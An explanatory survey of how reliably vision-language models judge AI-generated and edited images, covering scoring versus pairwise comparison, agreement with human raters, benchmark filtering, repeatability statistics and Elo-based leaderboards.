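# How reliable vision-language models are as judges of generated images

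## How vision-language models are used to judge generated images

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Many papers call it a multimodal large language model (MLLM). Developers of image generators now use VLMs as judges in place of human raters, who are slower and cost more. They give the VLM one or more generated images, along with the prompt used to generate them, and ask for a score or a choice. They use its verdicts to rank competing generators, to pick one image out of several, and as the reward in training.

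A text-to-image system turns a written prompt into a picture. An image-editing system takes one or more pictures and an instruction such as "make the cup blue", and must make that change without altering anything else. Many of these systems are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, so the same prompt produces a different picture each time the starting noise changes.

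Given the prompt "a red cup to the left of two green books", anyone can check the number of cups and books, their colours, and which side the cup is on. The prompt doesn't specify whether the books lie flat or stand upright, or whether the picture is a photograph or a watercolour. Countless pictures satisfy it, and some are much nicer to look at than others. Answers in mathematics and computer code can often be checked automatically. Images are harder to verify that way, as Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues note in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026).

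People also disagree about pictures. In *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), trained annotators ranked pictures made for the same prompt, and two annotators agreed on the better picture in only about 65% of pairs. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) used a web app where people wrote prompts and chose between two pictures. Experts then tried to guess those choices without knowing what the user had in mind, which put them at a disadvantage. They scored 68.0%, against 56.8% for random guessing (a guess earned half a point if only the expert or only the user called a tie). Because taste differs, a judge with one fixed standard can at best learn what most people like. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) instead fits rewards to individual users, including 631 from the Pick-a-Pic data.

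### What the judge receives and what it returns

Suppose a generator is given the cup prompt and produces an attractive image, but with the cup to the right of the books. Researchers can have a vision-language model judge this image in three ways.

In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one image and gives it a score. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical instruction, which lists criteria including adherence to the prompt, visual quality and correct spatial relationships, and asks for a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). A sound reply to the misplaced cup might be "The cup is red and both books are green, but the cup is on the wrong side. Rating: 3." Software then extracts the 3. A judge that overlooked the swap might return a 5, and a reader couldn't detect the mistake from the number alone.

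Some methods ask for several scores and combine them. Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *VIEScore*, have the judge rate from 0 to 10 how well the picture fits the request and, separately, how natural and how free of distortion it looks. The overall score is

O = √( min(α₁, …, αₘ) × min(β₁, …, βₙ) )

where the α are the scores for fit and the β are the scores for visual quality. Because the formula takes the lowest score in each group, a high mark cannot hide a low one beside it. If the cup picture gets 4 for fit, 9 for naturalness and 8 for freedom from distortion, the result is √(4 × 8), or about 5.7 out of 10. A judge that missed the swap and gave 10 for fit would produce √(10 × 8), about 8.9.

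In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two images made for the same request and names the better one, or declares a tie if the rules allow it. For example, the picture with the misplaced cup might be compared with a plainer one that has the cup on the left. Khan and colleagues tell the judge to choose the more faithful image, so the plainer one should win. They allow four replies: A, B, both equally good, or both unacceptable. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) forbids ties and asks the judge twice, swapping the pictures' positions the second time. If both replies name the same picture, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. If the replies conflict, each gets 0.5. The judge returns a structured record with its reasoning on each criterion, a score from 1 to 6, the letter of the better picture and a confidence between 0 and 1.

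In reference-guided scoring, the judge sees an image known to be correct alongside the one it is scoring. Here the reference would be a checked picture with the cup on the left, which should make the swap easier to notice. Khan and colleagues point out that good references are often missing for open-ended tasks. A correct picture can also differ from the reference in anything the prompt left open, such as whether the books are upright or flat.

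### The families of automatic judge

Several simpler methods came before prompted VLMs, and some are still in use. In 2023 the main measure of image generators was still the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a batch of generated pictures with those of real photographs and does not use the prompts. When Kirstain and colleagues compared nine generators, FID's ranking was almost the reverse of the human raters' ranking, with a correlation of −0.90.

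CLIP-based scores do use the prompt. CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with their captions. It turns an image into one list of numbers, a vector, and a text into another, and its training pushed the vectors of matching pairs to point the same way. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, defined a score from this:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here c is the text's vector, v is the image's, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The factor 2.5 stretches the scale, because the observed cosines ran only from about 0 to 0.4. The score was meant for captions of existing images, but researchers later used it to judge generated images against prompts. This use has a serious weakness, because CLIP can lose word order and so confuse "the moon is over the cow" with "the cow is over the moon" (Lin 2024, *VQAScore*). A prompt for a cup and two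 books can cause the same confusion. Ku and colleagues also put the average for any decent generator between 0.25 and 0.35, which leaves little room to tell two generators apart.

A reward model is a model trained on human preferences to score outputs. Xu and colleagues collected 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts and used them to train ImageReward, which they built on BLIP, another model that links images and text. For each pair, training reduces the loss

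−log σ(s₁ − s₂)

where s₁ is the score of the picture that people preferred, s₂ is the score of the other, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. PickScore, the reward model of Kirstain and colleagues, applies nearly the same rule to CLIP, with more than half a million choices from their web app, and treats a tie as half a win for each side. These models learn from pairs but afterwards score one picture at a time. HPSv2 (2023) also started from CLIP, while *HPSv3* (2025) started from a small VLM and reported a correlation of 0.94 between its ranking of generators and people's. The early reward models have since lost ground on pictures from newer generators.

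TIFA (2023) and Davidsonian Scene Graph (2024) use a language model to turn the prompt into questions, which a vision model then answers from the picture. For the running example, the questions might be "Is there a cup?", "Is it red?", "Are there two books?", "Are they green?" and "Is the cup to the left of the books?" The score depends on how many answers are correct. The misplaced cup would fail only the last question, which would identify the error. But the questions can be poor. Lin reports that for the prompt "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", Davidsonian Scene Graph generated the useless question "Is there another person?"

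VQAScore puts the whole prompt into a yes-or-no question for a VLM, such as whether the figure shows "a red cup to the left of two green books". The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as the next word. Two images that would both get a written "Yes" can therefore get different scores, for example 0.91 and 0.74. Lin, who developed the method, argues that this is more precise than asking for a written score, because models asked for one often give most images a similar number, such as 90, whether or not they match the prompt.

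VIEScore was an early judge that prompted a VLM directly. It needs no training, gives reasons, and can be adapted from generation to editing by changing the instruction. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) then compared scoring, pair comparison and batch ranking. The judges in that study rated written answers about images, so it did not test how well VLMs judge generated images. Prompted VLMs have since become the usual choice, and the strongest of them beat most specialised reward models in tests by Hu and colleagues.

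### What the verdicts are for, and what errors cost

Leaderboards turn many verdicts into a ranking of generators. Li and colleagues use Elo ratings, which come from chess. The model assumes that generator i beats generator j with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

and finds the ratings R that best explain the recorded wins. A lead of 100 points means an expected win in about 64% of comparisons. When the judge errs, the ranking can mislead developers about which design works and buyers about which system to choose.

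When a judge is used to rank generators, random errors do less harm than systematic ones. Suppose a judge picks the image that people prefer in 70% of pairs and errs at random in the rest. A generator that people prefer 60% of the time will then appear to win 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%. Its lead is smaller, but more comparisons will reveal it. If a judge never notices left-right swaps, however, it will favour generators that make them, and no number of comparisons will correct that. Rankings do go wrong in practice. Among seven editing systems that Li and colleagues examined, pointwise scores put Google's Nano Banana fourth, although human voters on the public leaderboard LMArena had ranked it first.

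In the second use, best-of-N selection, the generator makes N pictures and the user gets the one the judge picks. If the judge picks wrongly, the user misses a better picture that was already made. The gains can still be large. Kirstain and colleagues found that PickScore's selections beat the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. Hu and colleagues had seven VLM judges each choose from eight candidates in a knockout tournament. Judges that agreed more with people picked better outputs. With GPT-5 choosing, the generator FLUX's score on a benchmark of difficult prompts rose from 73% to 79%.

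In a knockout, the best of eight pictures has to win three rounds, so a judge that is right 75% of the time in each round will find it in only about 42% of cases. Picking by highest score can also fail, because the winner is often a picture whose score is too high by mistake, and a larger N gives more chances for such a mistake. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose prettier images than plain CLIP did, sometimes even when they followed the prompt less closely. A judge with this preference could choose an attractive picture with the cup on the wrong side.

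A judge's scores can also be used to train the generator. Xu and colleagues let a diffusion model remove most of the noise, predict the finished picture from a randomly chosen late step (between 30 and 40 of 40), and score that prediction with ImageReward. They then adjust the generator's weights to raise the score. An error in the judge's scoring therefore affects everything the generator makes afterwards, not just one picture or ranking. If the misplaced cup scores as high as the correct one, training won't correct its position. If the judge also favors warm light, the generator learns to produce it. Khan and colleagues infer from the errors that judges missed in their tests that judges used this way may reinforce the faults they should correct.

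For its verdicts to hold up in these uses, a judge needs the following properties:

- Human agreement: it picks the picture that people prefer, or its scores rise and fall with theirs.
- Repeatability: it gives the same verdict when someone asks exactly the same thing again.
- Indifference to order: the same picture wins when the two change places. The order reversal rate is the share of pairs in which the verdict changes.
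- Calibration: when it states an 80% chance of being right, it is right about 80% of the time.
- Indifference to wording: an instruction with the same meaning in other words leads to the same verdict.
- Error sensitivity: its verdict worsens when someone moves the cup to the wrong side.
- Invariance: its verdict stays the same under a change that leaves quality the same, such as an invisible difference in how the file is stored.
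- Domain transfer: its accuracy on one kind of image, task, generator or audience holds on another.

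## Agreement with human preferences

Researchers usually test a judge on pairs of images that people have already compared. The judge's pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the image that people preferred. Random guessing would score 50%, so a judge that scores 60% is much closer to guessing than to full agreement.

### Accuracy, kappa and rank correlation

Accuracy depends on how ties are treated. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4V compare written answers about images, it matched the human verdict in 77.3% of pairs when they excluded ties, but in only 63.6% when they allowed "tie" as a third verdict. These figures are not directly comparable, because random guessing would also do worse with three options than with two.

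The 50% baseline holds only if both answers are equally common. Suppose a developer compares a new generator with its predecessor on 100 prompts. People prefer the new generator's picture 90 times. The judge also names it 90 times, but not always for the same prompts:

| | People prefer the new generator | People prefer the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Judge names the new generator | 82 | 8 |
| Judge names the old one | 8 | 2 |

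The judge agrees with people on 84 pairs out of 100, which looks good. Yet it found only 2 of the 10 pairs in which the old generator had done better. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge chose at random but named each generator as often as it actually did. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. In the example, pₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11. A program that always answered "new" would reach 90% accuracy and a kappa of 0.

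A lower accuracy can go with a much higher kappa. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label 400 prompts as strict, neutral or open, depending on how literally the user wanted them taken. Two authors labeled the same prompts by hand, and their labels matched Gemini's for 311 prompts (77.8%). Given how often each of the three labels was used, only about 34% would match by chance, so kappa is 0.66.

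For balanced pairs, kappa adds no information beyond accuracy. If the judge sees each pair once in each order, the preferred picture comes first exactly half the time, so the agreement expected by chance (pₑ) is 0.5 and kappa equals 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5.

A leaderboard needs something else, namely a ranking of generators that matches the ranking people would give. Spearman's rank correlation measures this:

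ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of generators and d is the difference between a generator's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. In *Blending Concepts* (2026), a benchmark of visual metaphors, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B each judged 11 generators. Their rankings correlated at 0.991 when the judges answered multiple-choice questions about the pictures, and at 0.936 when they gave scores from 1 to 5. With 11 generators, 0.991 is the value that results when two neighbours trade places and the rest stay put. If those neighbours are first and second, the leaderboard names a different winner and the correlation is still 0.991. These rankings also both came from VLMs, and two judges can agree because they make the same mistake.

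### Multimodal RewardBench 2

Most of the recent accuracy figures for judges of generated images come from the benchmark of Hu and colleagues, because several later papers reused its pairs. It has four tasks, including text-to-image generation and image editing, with 1,000 pairs each. The prompts come mostly from existing benchmarks and are hard for current systems. The text-to-image pictures come from eight generators, from Stable Diffusion 3.5 to GPT-Image-1 and Imagen 4 Ultra.

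Nine VLMs compared the images in each pair before any person saw them: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, three sizes of Gemma 3, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each model judged every pair in both orders, giving 18 verdicts per pair. If at least 90% of the verdicts (in practice, 17 of the 18) were for the same image, the researchers discarded the pair because it was too easy to reveal differences between judges.

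Three professional annotators then compared each remaining pair without knowing which generator had made which picture. They rated each picture for faithfulness to the prompt and for quality, gave reasons, and chose between the two on a graded scale. Answers in the middle of the scale, where the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure, counted as ties. The researchers dropped a pair if the annotators' ratings were more than four points apart, if the average was close to the midpoint, or if the majority called a tie. About half of the 5,900 annotated pairs remained. Excluding ties, annotators agreed with one another 95.3% of the time on the remaining text-to-image pairs and 96.3% on the remaining editing pairs.

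The judges compared the surviving pairs under instructions that closely followed the annotators' criteria. These are their accuracies in percent, with a split according to whether one generator made both pictures or two generators made one each:

| Judge | Text-to-image, all pairs | One generator | Two generators | Editing, all pairs | One generator | Two generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
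| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 70.4 | 79.7 | 74.9 | 71.0 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 66.8 | 75.6 | 73.8 | 71.7 | 76.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 68.4 | 73.4 | 71.3 | 66.7 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 61.6 | 71.4 | 68.2 | 65.6 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 59.1 | 71.0 | 67.3 | 64.5 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | – | – | 65.0 | – | – |

Each pair counts once in each order, so the simple rule for kappa applies. On the text-to-image task, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 74.4% corresponds to a kappa of 0.49, and GPT-4o's 60.3% to a kappa of 0.21. Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o, long a common choice of judge, is no longer suitable for evaluating the best current generators. The small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.4% on the same task, which is no better than chance.

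Small gaps in the table may be due to chance. With 1,000 pairs, a result of 74% has a margin of error of nearly three points either way. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 on text-to-image is therefore fairly convincing, but its 1.1-point lead on editing is not.

#### Pairs from one generator

Every judge in the table did worse when both pictures came from the same generator. The benchmark's examples suggest that this is because two pictures from one generator tend to be similar in style and quality, so the choice often depends on a detail. In one pair made by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the less preferred picture had the wrong number of people. In a pair from two generators, people preferred GPT-Image-1's picture because FLUX's left out the railway underpass in the prompt.

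This matters because leaderboards compare pictures from different generators, so the higher column applies to them, while best-of-N selection and training compare pictures from a single generator. At 70.4% per round, Gemini 3 Pro would find the best of eight pictures in a three-round knockout only about 35% of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B, at 59.1%, would find it about 21% of the time.

#### Voting and best-of-N selection

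Asking the same judge several times barely improves its accuracy. Hu and colleagues took 300 pairs from each of their four tasks, collected up to nine independent verdicts on each pair, and used the majority verdict. The accuracy of the GPT and Gemini judges rose by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, rising from 71.3% to 72.5%, while the Qwen3-VL judges did not improve.

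If that judge's errors were random, with each verdict on every pair having a 71.3% chance of being correct, a majority vote of nine would be right about 92% of the time, a gain of about 21 points. The actual gain was a tiny fraction of that, so the judge must be getting mostly the same pairs wrong each time.

In Hu and colleagues' best-of-eight experiments, a judge's accuracy on the benchmark correlated strongly with the quality of the outputs it picked. Pearson's r, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, was above 0.8 for each of two base models on each of the four tasks.

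This correlation is encouraging, but with seven judges an r of 0.8 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.97. The consistency across eight comparisons makes a very weak relationship unlikely, although the comparisons are not independent because they all use the same seven judges. The researchers left out GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 because those models often serve as evaluators in such benchmarks. Where a VLM scored the final outputs, part of the correlation may still reflect agreement between automatic judges.

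### Later judges on the same pairs

*RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models on the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 70.8% on text-to-image and 71.7% on editing, GPT-5.4 reached 67.5% and 68.5%, and Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, reached 72.7% and 73.7%. The paper also lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74.4% and 74.9%, but these are exactly the figures for Gemini 3 Pro in the original benchmark, so they may be carried over from there. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports 70.8% for Gemini 3 Flash on text-to-image.

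None of these general-purpose models clearly outperforms Gemini 3 Pro. Open models improved more and have almost caught up on text-to-image, where their best result rose from 64.1% to 72.7%. Kan and colleagues trained a model with only nine billion parameters specifically to judge edits, and it reached 75.4%.

GPT-5.4 scored 3.0 points lower than GPT-5 on text-to-image and 5.3 points lower on editing, but the two papers used different instructions, so this does not show that it is a worse judge. Both papers tested Qwen3-VL-235B, which scored 62.0% on text-to-image in Hu and colleagues' test and 66.6% in Kan and colleagues'. The format can matter even more. *CheckDistill* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) scored each edited picture separately, and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 64.3% of the editing pairs. Accuracy therefore depends on the instruction and format as well as the model, so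 gaps of a few points between papers are weak evidence that one model is a better judge than another.

### What 74% against 95% means

Annotators almost always reached the same verdict on the pairs in the benchmark (95% agreement), while Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge, went against that verdict in about one pair in four (74% agreement). Differences in taste therefore cannot explain most of the judge's misses. However, these figures only partly support the conclusion that the judge is wrong a quarter of the time and people a twentieth of the time.

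But the 74% applies to pairs that the researchers selected for difficulty. In ordinary use, some pairs are easy, such as a good picture against a ruined one. If easy pairs made up half of a developer's comparisons and the judge got 98% of them right, its overall accuracy would be about 86%. With fewer easy pairs it would be lower, so the benchmark score alone can't establish a judge's accuracy in a particular application.

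The filter can also make judges look more reliable than they are. It removed pairs on which the nine VLMs agreed, without anyone first checking whether they were right. If nearly all of them missed that a cup was on the wrong side and chose the prettier picture, that pair was removed too. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about mistakes that most judges share, which a second judge would not catch.

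The filtering could also put some of the judges at a disadvantage. The nine models that filtered the pairs were later tested as judges, and a pair was kept only if at least two of their verdicts dissented. Gemini 3 Pro and the Qwen3-VL models were not part of the filter, so no such condition applies to their verdicts. The effect on a strong model such as GPT-5 is probably small, since much of the dissent may have come from weak judges like the smallest Gemma.

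The newest Gemini also leads on GenAI-Bench, an older set of about 1,700 comparisons that did not go through this filter. Kan and colleagues report 73.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 67.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64.2% for GPT-5.4. The newest Gemini's lead is larger there than on the filtered pairs, so the filter did not create that lead.

#### The human figure

The annotators' 95% depends on how the pairs were selected as much as the judge's 74% does. The researchers kept pairs on which annotators agreed, then measured how much annotators agreed on them. The annotation company had also flagged disagreements for human reviewers, who corrected judgments they thought needed it. Without such steps, people agree far less. Agreement in ImageReward was about 65%. That figure comes from older generators and a different procedure, but it shows that 95% is far above the rate at which two people agree on an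 arbitrary pair.

The two percentages also measure different things, since the 95% is agreement among annotators and the 74% is a judge's agreement with the annotators' majority. A fairer comparison would score new annotators, who had no part in choosing the pairs or setting the labels, against the same majority verdicts as the judge.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, but with questions about what is in an image rather than preferences. Their team wrote questions about generated and real images, and at least three other experts checked each standard question and settled disagreements. Five experts who had not worked on the questions then took the test, as did 23 models. Gemini 3 Pro beat the best of the five by about eight points overall. On questions about the content of images, it scored 91.0% and the best expert scored 80.6%.

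Some of that lead came from knowledge rather than visual perception. On questions about terms that need outside knowledge, the model got 90% right and the best expert 62%, even though the experts could look things up. Answering questions about one image also doesn't show that a model will pick the picture people like. Still, the result shows that the choice of human standard matters, because a model can fall well short of the consensus of several people and yet do better than any one of them working alone.

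Dropping disputed pairs raises the scores of judges too. Some pairs in GenAI-Bench had mismatched images or wrong labels, so Kan and colleagues had three experts label them again and kept only the pairs for which all three chose the original label. GPT-5.4 rose from 64.2% to 74.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 65.8% to 75.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 73.9% to 84.8%. The judges themselves were unchanged, so about ten points of their apparent error had come from pairs whose labels were wrong or open to dispute.

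#### From accuracy to reliability

Even a fair accuracy figure doesn't show which pairs the judge gets wrong. Ban and colleagues, who work partly at the company behind the LMArena leaderboard, used the judging instruction from Multimodal RewardBench 2 to compare tuned versions of the generator FLUX.2 with the original. One version, trained only to maximize a reward model's score, won 50.7% of comparisons with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge and 41.7% with GPT-5.4. A developer would have concluded that this version was about as good as the original using Gemini, but worse using GPT-5.4. Some of the gap may be due to selection, since the researchers reported the best-performing training checkpoint and Gemini was their main judge.

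The judges agreed more closely with each other and with people on the final versions of the generator, which were trained on several rewards. These versions won between 57% and 66% of comparisons, depending on the judge and the reward model. Human voters on the leaderboard put the tuned generator 69 Elo points above the original, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 60%. So a judge that gets many individual pairs wrong can still estimate roughly how much better one generator is than another, provided its errors don't favor either one. Biased errors would be expected with the version trained on a single reward, because it had learned to exploit features that an automatic scorer rates highly.

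A judge can also agree with people for the wrong reason, since the benchmark records only one overall preference per pair. If the picture with the cup on the correct side is also prettier, a judge that considers only beauty will choose the same picture as people do. It will stop agreeing with them once a generator produces beautiful pictures with the cup on the wrong side.

### Whether one majority is the right target

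All these figures treat the majority verdict of a few people as the correct answer. This is reasonable for the position of the cup, because the prompt specifies where it should be. People who look carefully will agree, and a dissenting vote is probably a mistake.

When a comparison depends on taste, the majority of three votes may not match what most people prefer. If 60% of all viewers prefer picture A, three viewers drawn at random will produce a majority for A only 65% of the time. A judge that always chose the more popular picture would therefore agree with the three-vote majority on 65% of such pairs. If 80% of viewers preferred the same picture, it would agree on about 90%.

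Keeping only unanimous votes does not solve this. If 60% of people prefer one picture and 40% prefer the other, three viewers will all agree 28% of the time, and in nearly a quarter of those cases they will choose the less popular picture. Strict filters therefore remove most divided pairs, but some of those that remain have the wrong label despite a unanimous vote. Collecting more votes per pair would help but cost more.

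The prompts people write leave much to taste. Ban and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify about 10,000 prompts from users of the leaderboard. It labelled 31% as strict, meaning that unrequested additions would go against the user's wishes, and 24% as open, meaning that additions would be welcome. The rest were neutral. One open prompt was "cat in red moccasins". For a country road in an Impressionist style, the researchers count adding a woman or some flowers as a legitimate creative choice, but users will differ on whether they like the addition.

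Majority preference is a reasonable target for a company that must ship one generator to everyone, but not for a judge that picks one of eight pictures for a particular user. Even a judge that always agrees with the majority will pick the wrong picture whenever that user's favorite differs from the majority's. When preferences divide by culture, this happens to whole groups.

When people disagree about which of two images is better, it is more useful to test whether a judge predicts the share of people who prefer each one. If 60 of 100 people prefer image A, accuracy counts a judge that predicts 60% for A and a judge that predicts nearly 100% as equally correct, even though only the first matches the split. Measuring the split reliably takes many more than three votes per pair.

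## Scoring one image versus comparing two

A model can agree with people more often when it compares two images than when it scores them one at a time, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on edited pictures suggest. Several recent studies recommend comparison as more accurate and more repeatable.

### Repeatability

VLMs often change their verdict when asked the same question again, because they choose each word of a reply at random, weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At 0, the model always chooses the most probable word. At higher settings, it might rate the picture with the misplaced cup 3 on one run and 4 on the next.

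A judge can be perfectly repeatable and still wrong, for example if it overlooks the cup's position and picks the prettier image every time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that grade essays, similarly found that grades changed little between runs, but each model had its own bias toward strictness or leniency. Averaging more runs therefore only "sharpens a biased estimate". Between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs came from the temperature the researchers had chosen. Lowering it made the grades more repeatable but left their strictness almost unchanged.

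Stable accuracy across runs doesn't prove that a judge gives each image the same verdict every time. In *InfoEdit* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the same 800 infographics, edited by GPT-Image-2, in five separate runs. Its agreement with the human majority averaged 0.924, with a standard deviation of only 0.007. But it could have disagreed with the majority on different images each time. If the verdicts were pass or fail, up to 15% of them could have changed between two runs without changing the agreement rate.

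Krippendorff's alpha measures repeatability from the individual verdicts, over any number of runs:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, or how often two runs give different verdicts on the same pair. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the verdicts were unrelated to the pairs. An alpha of 1 means the verdicts never change, and 0 means the runs agree no more than they would by chance.

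Krippendorff's alpha measures how consistent a judge is, and calculating it doesn't require the correct answers. Suppose a judge compares ten pairs twice. It picks A both times for four pairs, B both times for four, and changes its verdict on two, so the observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 0.2. Ten of the 20 verdicts are A and ten are B, so two drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × (10/20) × (10/19), or 0.526. This is the expected disagreement, Dₑ. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.526, or 0.62, even though the two runs agree on 80% of the pairs.

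### The same models in both formats

Li and colleagues ran the most complete test of the two formats on generated images. They had three small open VLMs and UnifiedReward, a reward model built on Qwen3-VL 8B, judge pairs of images that people had already judged. In the score format, the image with the higher score counted as the judge's choice.

The pairs came from GenAI-Bench and from a benchmark of edited images by Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EditScore*, which Li and colleagues call EditScore-Bench. For the latter, two experts looked at five edits of the same picture, discussed them and sorted them into tiers. Only pictures from different tiers became pairs, so the benchmark has no ties. These are the accuracies in percent:

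| Judge | GenAI-Bench generation, scores | Comparisons | GenAI-Bench editing, scores | Comparisons | EditScore-Bench, scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 49.1 | 60.5 | 73.4 | 83.9 | 58.3 | 83.7 |
| GLM 4.6V Flash | 48.2 | 54.7 | 73.2 | 81.3 | 68.3 | 87.2 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 50.7 | 61.9 | 66.4 | 83.1 | 53.4 | 75.0 |
| UnifiedReward | 64.2 | 67.0 | 81.5 | 82.5 | 75.0 | 73.3 |

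The three general-purpose models did better with comparisons on every set, by 6.5 to 25.4 points. UnifiedReward gained much less, and on EditScore-Bench it did 1.7 points worse, which could be chance. This suggests that the format matters most for models that haven't been trained to judge images. In *GEditBench v2*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four VLMs on edited images and also found that comparison agreed better with people. It did better on all three criteria: whether the edit followed the instruction, how good the picture looked, and whether the rest of it had stayed the same.

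To measure repeatability, Li and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL 8B five times on identical inputs in each format. They converted each pair of scores into a verdict (first picture better, second better, or tie) to calculate alpha the same way for both formats. Alpha was higher with comparisons than with scores, rising from 0.58 to 0.71 on EditScore-Bench, from 0.73 to 0.86 on GenAI-Bench, and from 0.52 to 0.66 on 500 pairs from GEdit-Bench prompts.

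In a separate analysis, 23.5% of the EditScore-Bench pairs got tied scores. At that rate, and if the other verdicts split evenly between the two images, an alpha of 0.58 means that two runs disagree on about 28% of pairs. For comparisons without ties, an alpha of 0.71 means they disagree on about 15%. Ties account for part of the difference, because a one-point change in either score can turn a tie into a win, and alpha counts that as a full disagreement. The pictures were in the same order in every run, so the results don't show whether swapping them would change the verdict.

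### From verdicts to an Elo ranking

The Elo formula predicts a result from two ratings. In chess, each actual result then changes both players' ratings:

R′ = R + K(S − P)

After each comparison, a generator's rating changes by K × (S − P), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, P is the expected result, and K sets the size of the step. Suppose generator A has a rating of 1000, generator B has 1100, and K is 32. A's expected result is 0.36. If the judge prefers A's picture, A gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20.5 points, and B loses as many. A tie would still bring A about 4.5 points, because 0.5 is higher than the expected 0.36. A win for B would move the ratings by only about 11.5 points.

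With such step-by-step updates, the final ratings depend on the order in which the results arrive. Li and colleagues avoid this by fitting all the results at once. They choose the ratings that maximize

L = Σ Wᵢⱼ ln P(i beats j)

where Wᵢⱼ is the number of times generator i beat generator j, and a tie adds half a win to each side. With only two generators the solution is simple. If one wins 75 of 100 comparisons, its lead is 400 × log₁₀(75/25), or about 191 points.

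They then checked whether the ranking matched that of human voters on LMArena. For seven editing systems and the prompts of GEdit-Bench, the places were:

| Editing system | Human voters | Comparisons (Elo) | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT Image 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Bagel | 6 | 7 | 6 |
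| Step1X-Edit | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The rank correlation with the human voters is 0.86 for comparisons and 0.36 for scores, but we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the format, because the judge and the source of the scores also differed. Qwen3-VL 8B made the comparisons, whereas the scores came from GPT-4.1, and Li and colleagues took most of them from other papers. With only seven systems, a correlation of 0.36 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9.

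Scores can also rank generators well. *WeGenBench* (2026) ranked 16 generators by the average score of their pictures and compared that ranking with human preferences. Its best method for scoring how well the pictures matched their prompts reached a rank correlation of 0.91.

Li and colleagues' main leaderboard ranks 14 editing systems using a larger judge, Qwen3-VL-32B. In a separate test, that judge agreed with people on only 68.0% of pairs, but its ranking correlated with LMArena's human ranking at 0.87 for basic edits and 0.80 for edits that need reasoning, because many errors on single pairs cancel out over thousands of prompts. For prompts that combine several source images, the correlation was only 0.50, over nine systems. The researchers attribute this to LMArena's simpler prompts. If they are right, the human ranking is a poor standard for that task.

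### How tied scores affect the result

Most of these accuracy figures depend on how the researchers counted ties. Luo and colleagues give a judge credit only if it scores the preferred picture higher, so a tie counts as an error. On EditScore-Bench, Qwen3-VL 8B scored the preferred picture higher in 58.3% of pairs, lower in 18.2%, and the same as the other picture in 23.5%.

A judge that has to choose would get about half of those tied pairs right by guessing. If ties earned half a point, the accuracy of scoring would be about 70%, and the advantage of comparison would shrink from 25 points to about 14. Leaving ties out would give 76%, but that overstates scoring's accuracy because ties are more likely on difficult pairs. Some judges could also fall below 50% because the strict rule counts ties as errors, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 43.2% on this benchmark doesn't mean that it preferred the worse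 pictures.

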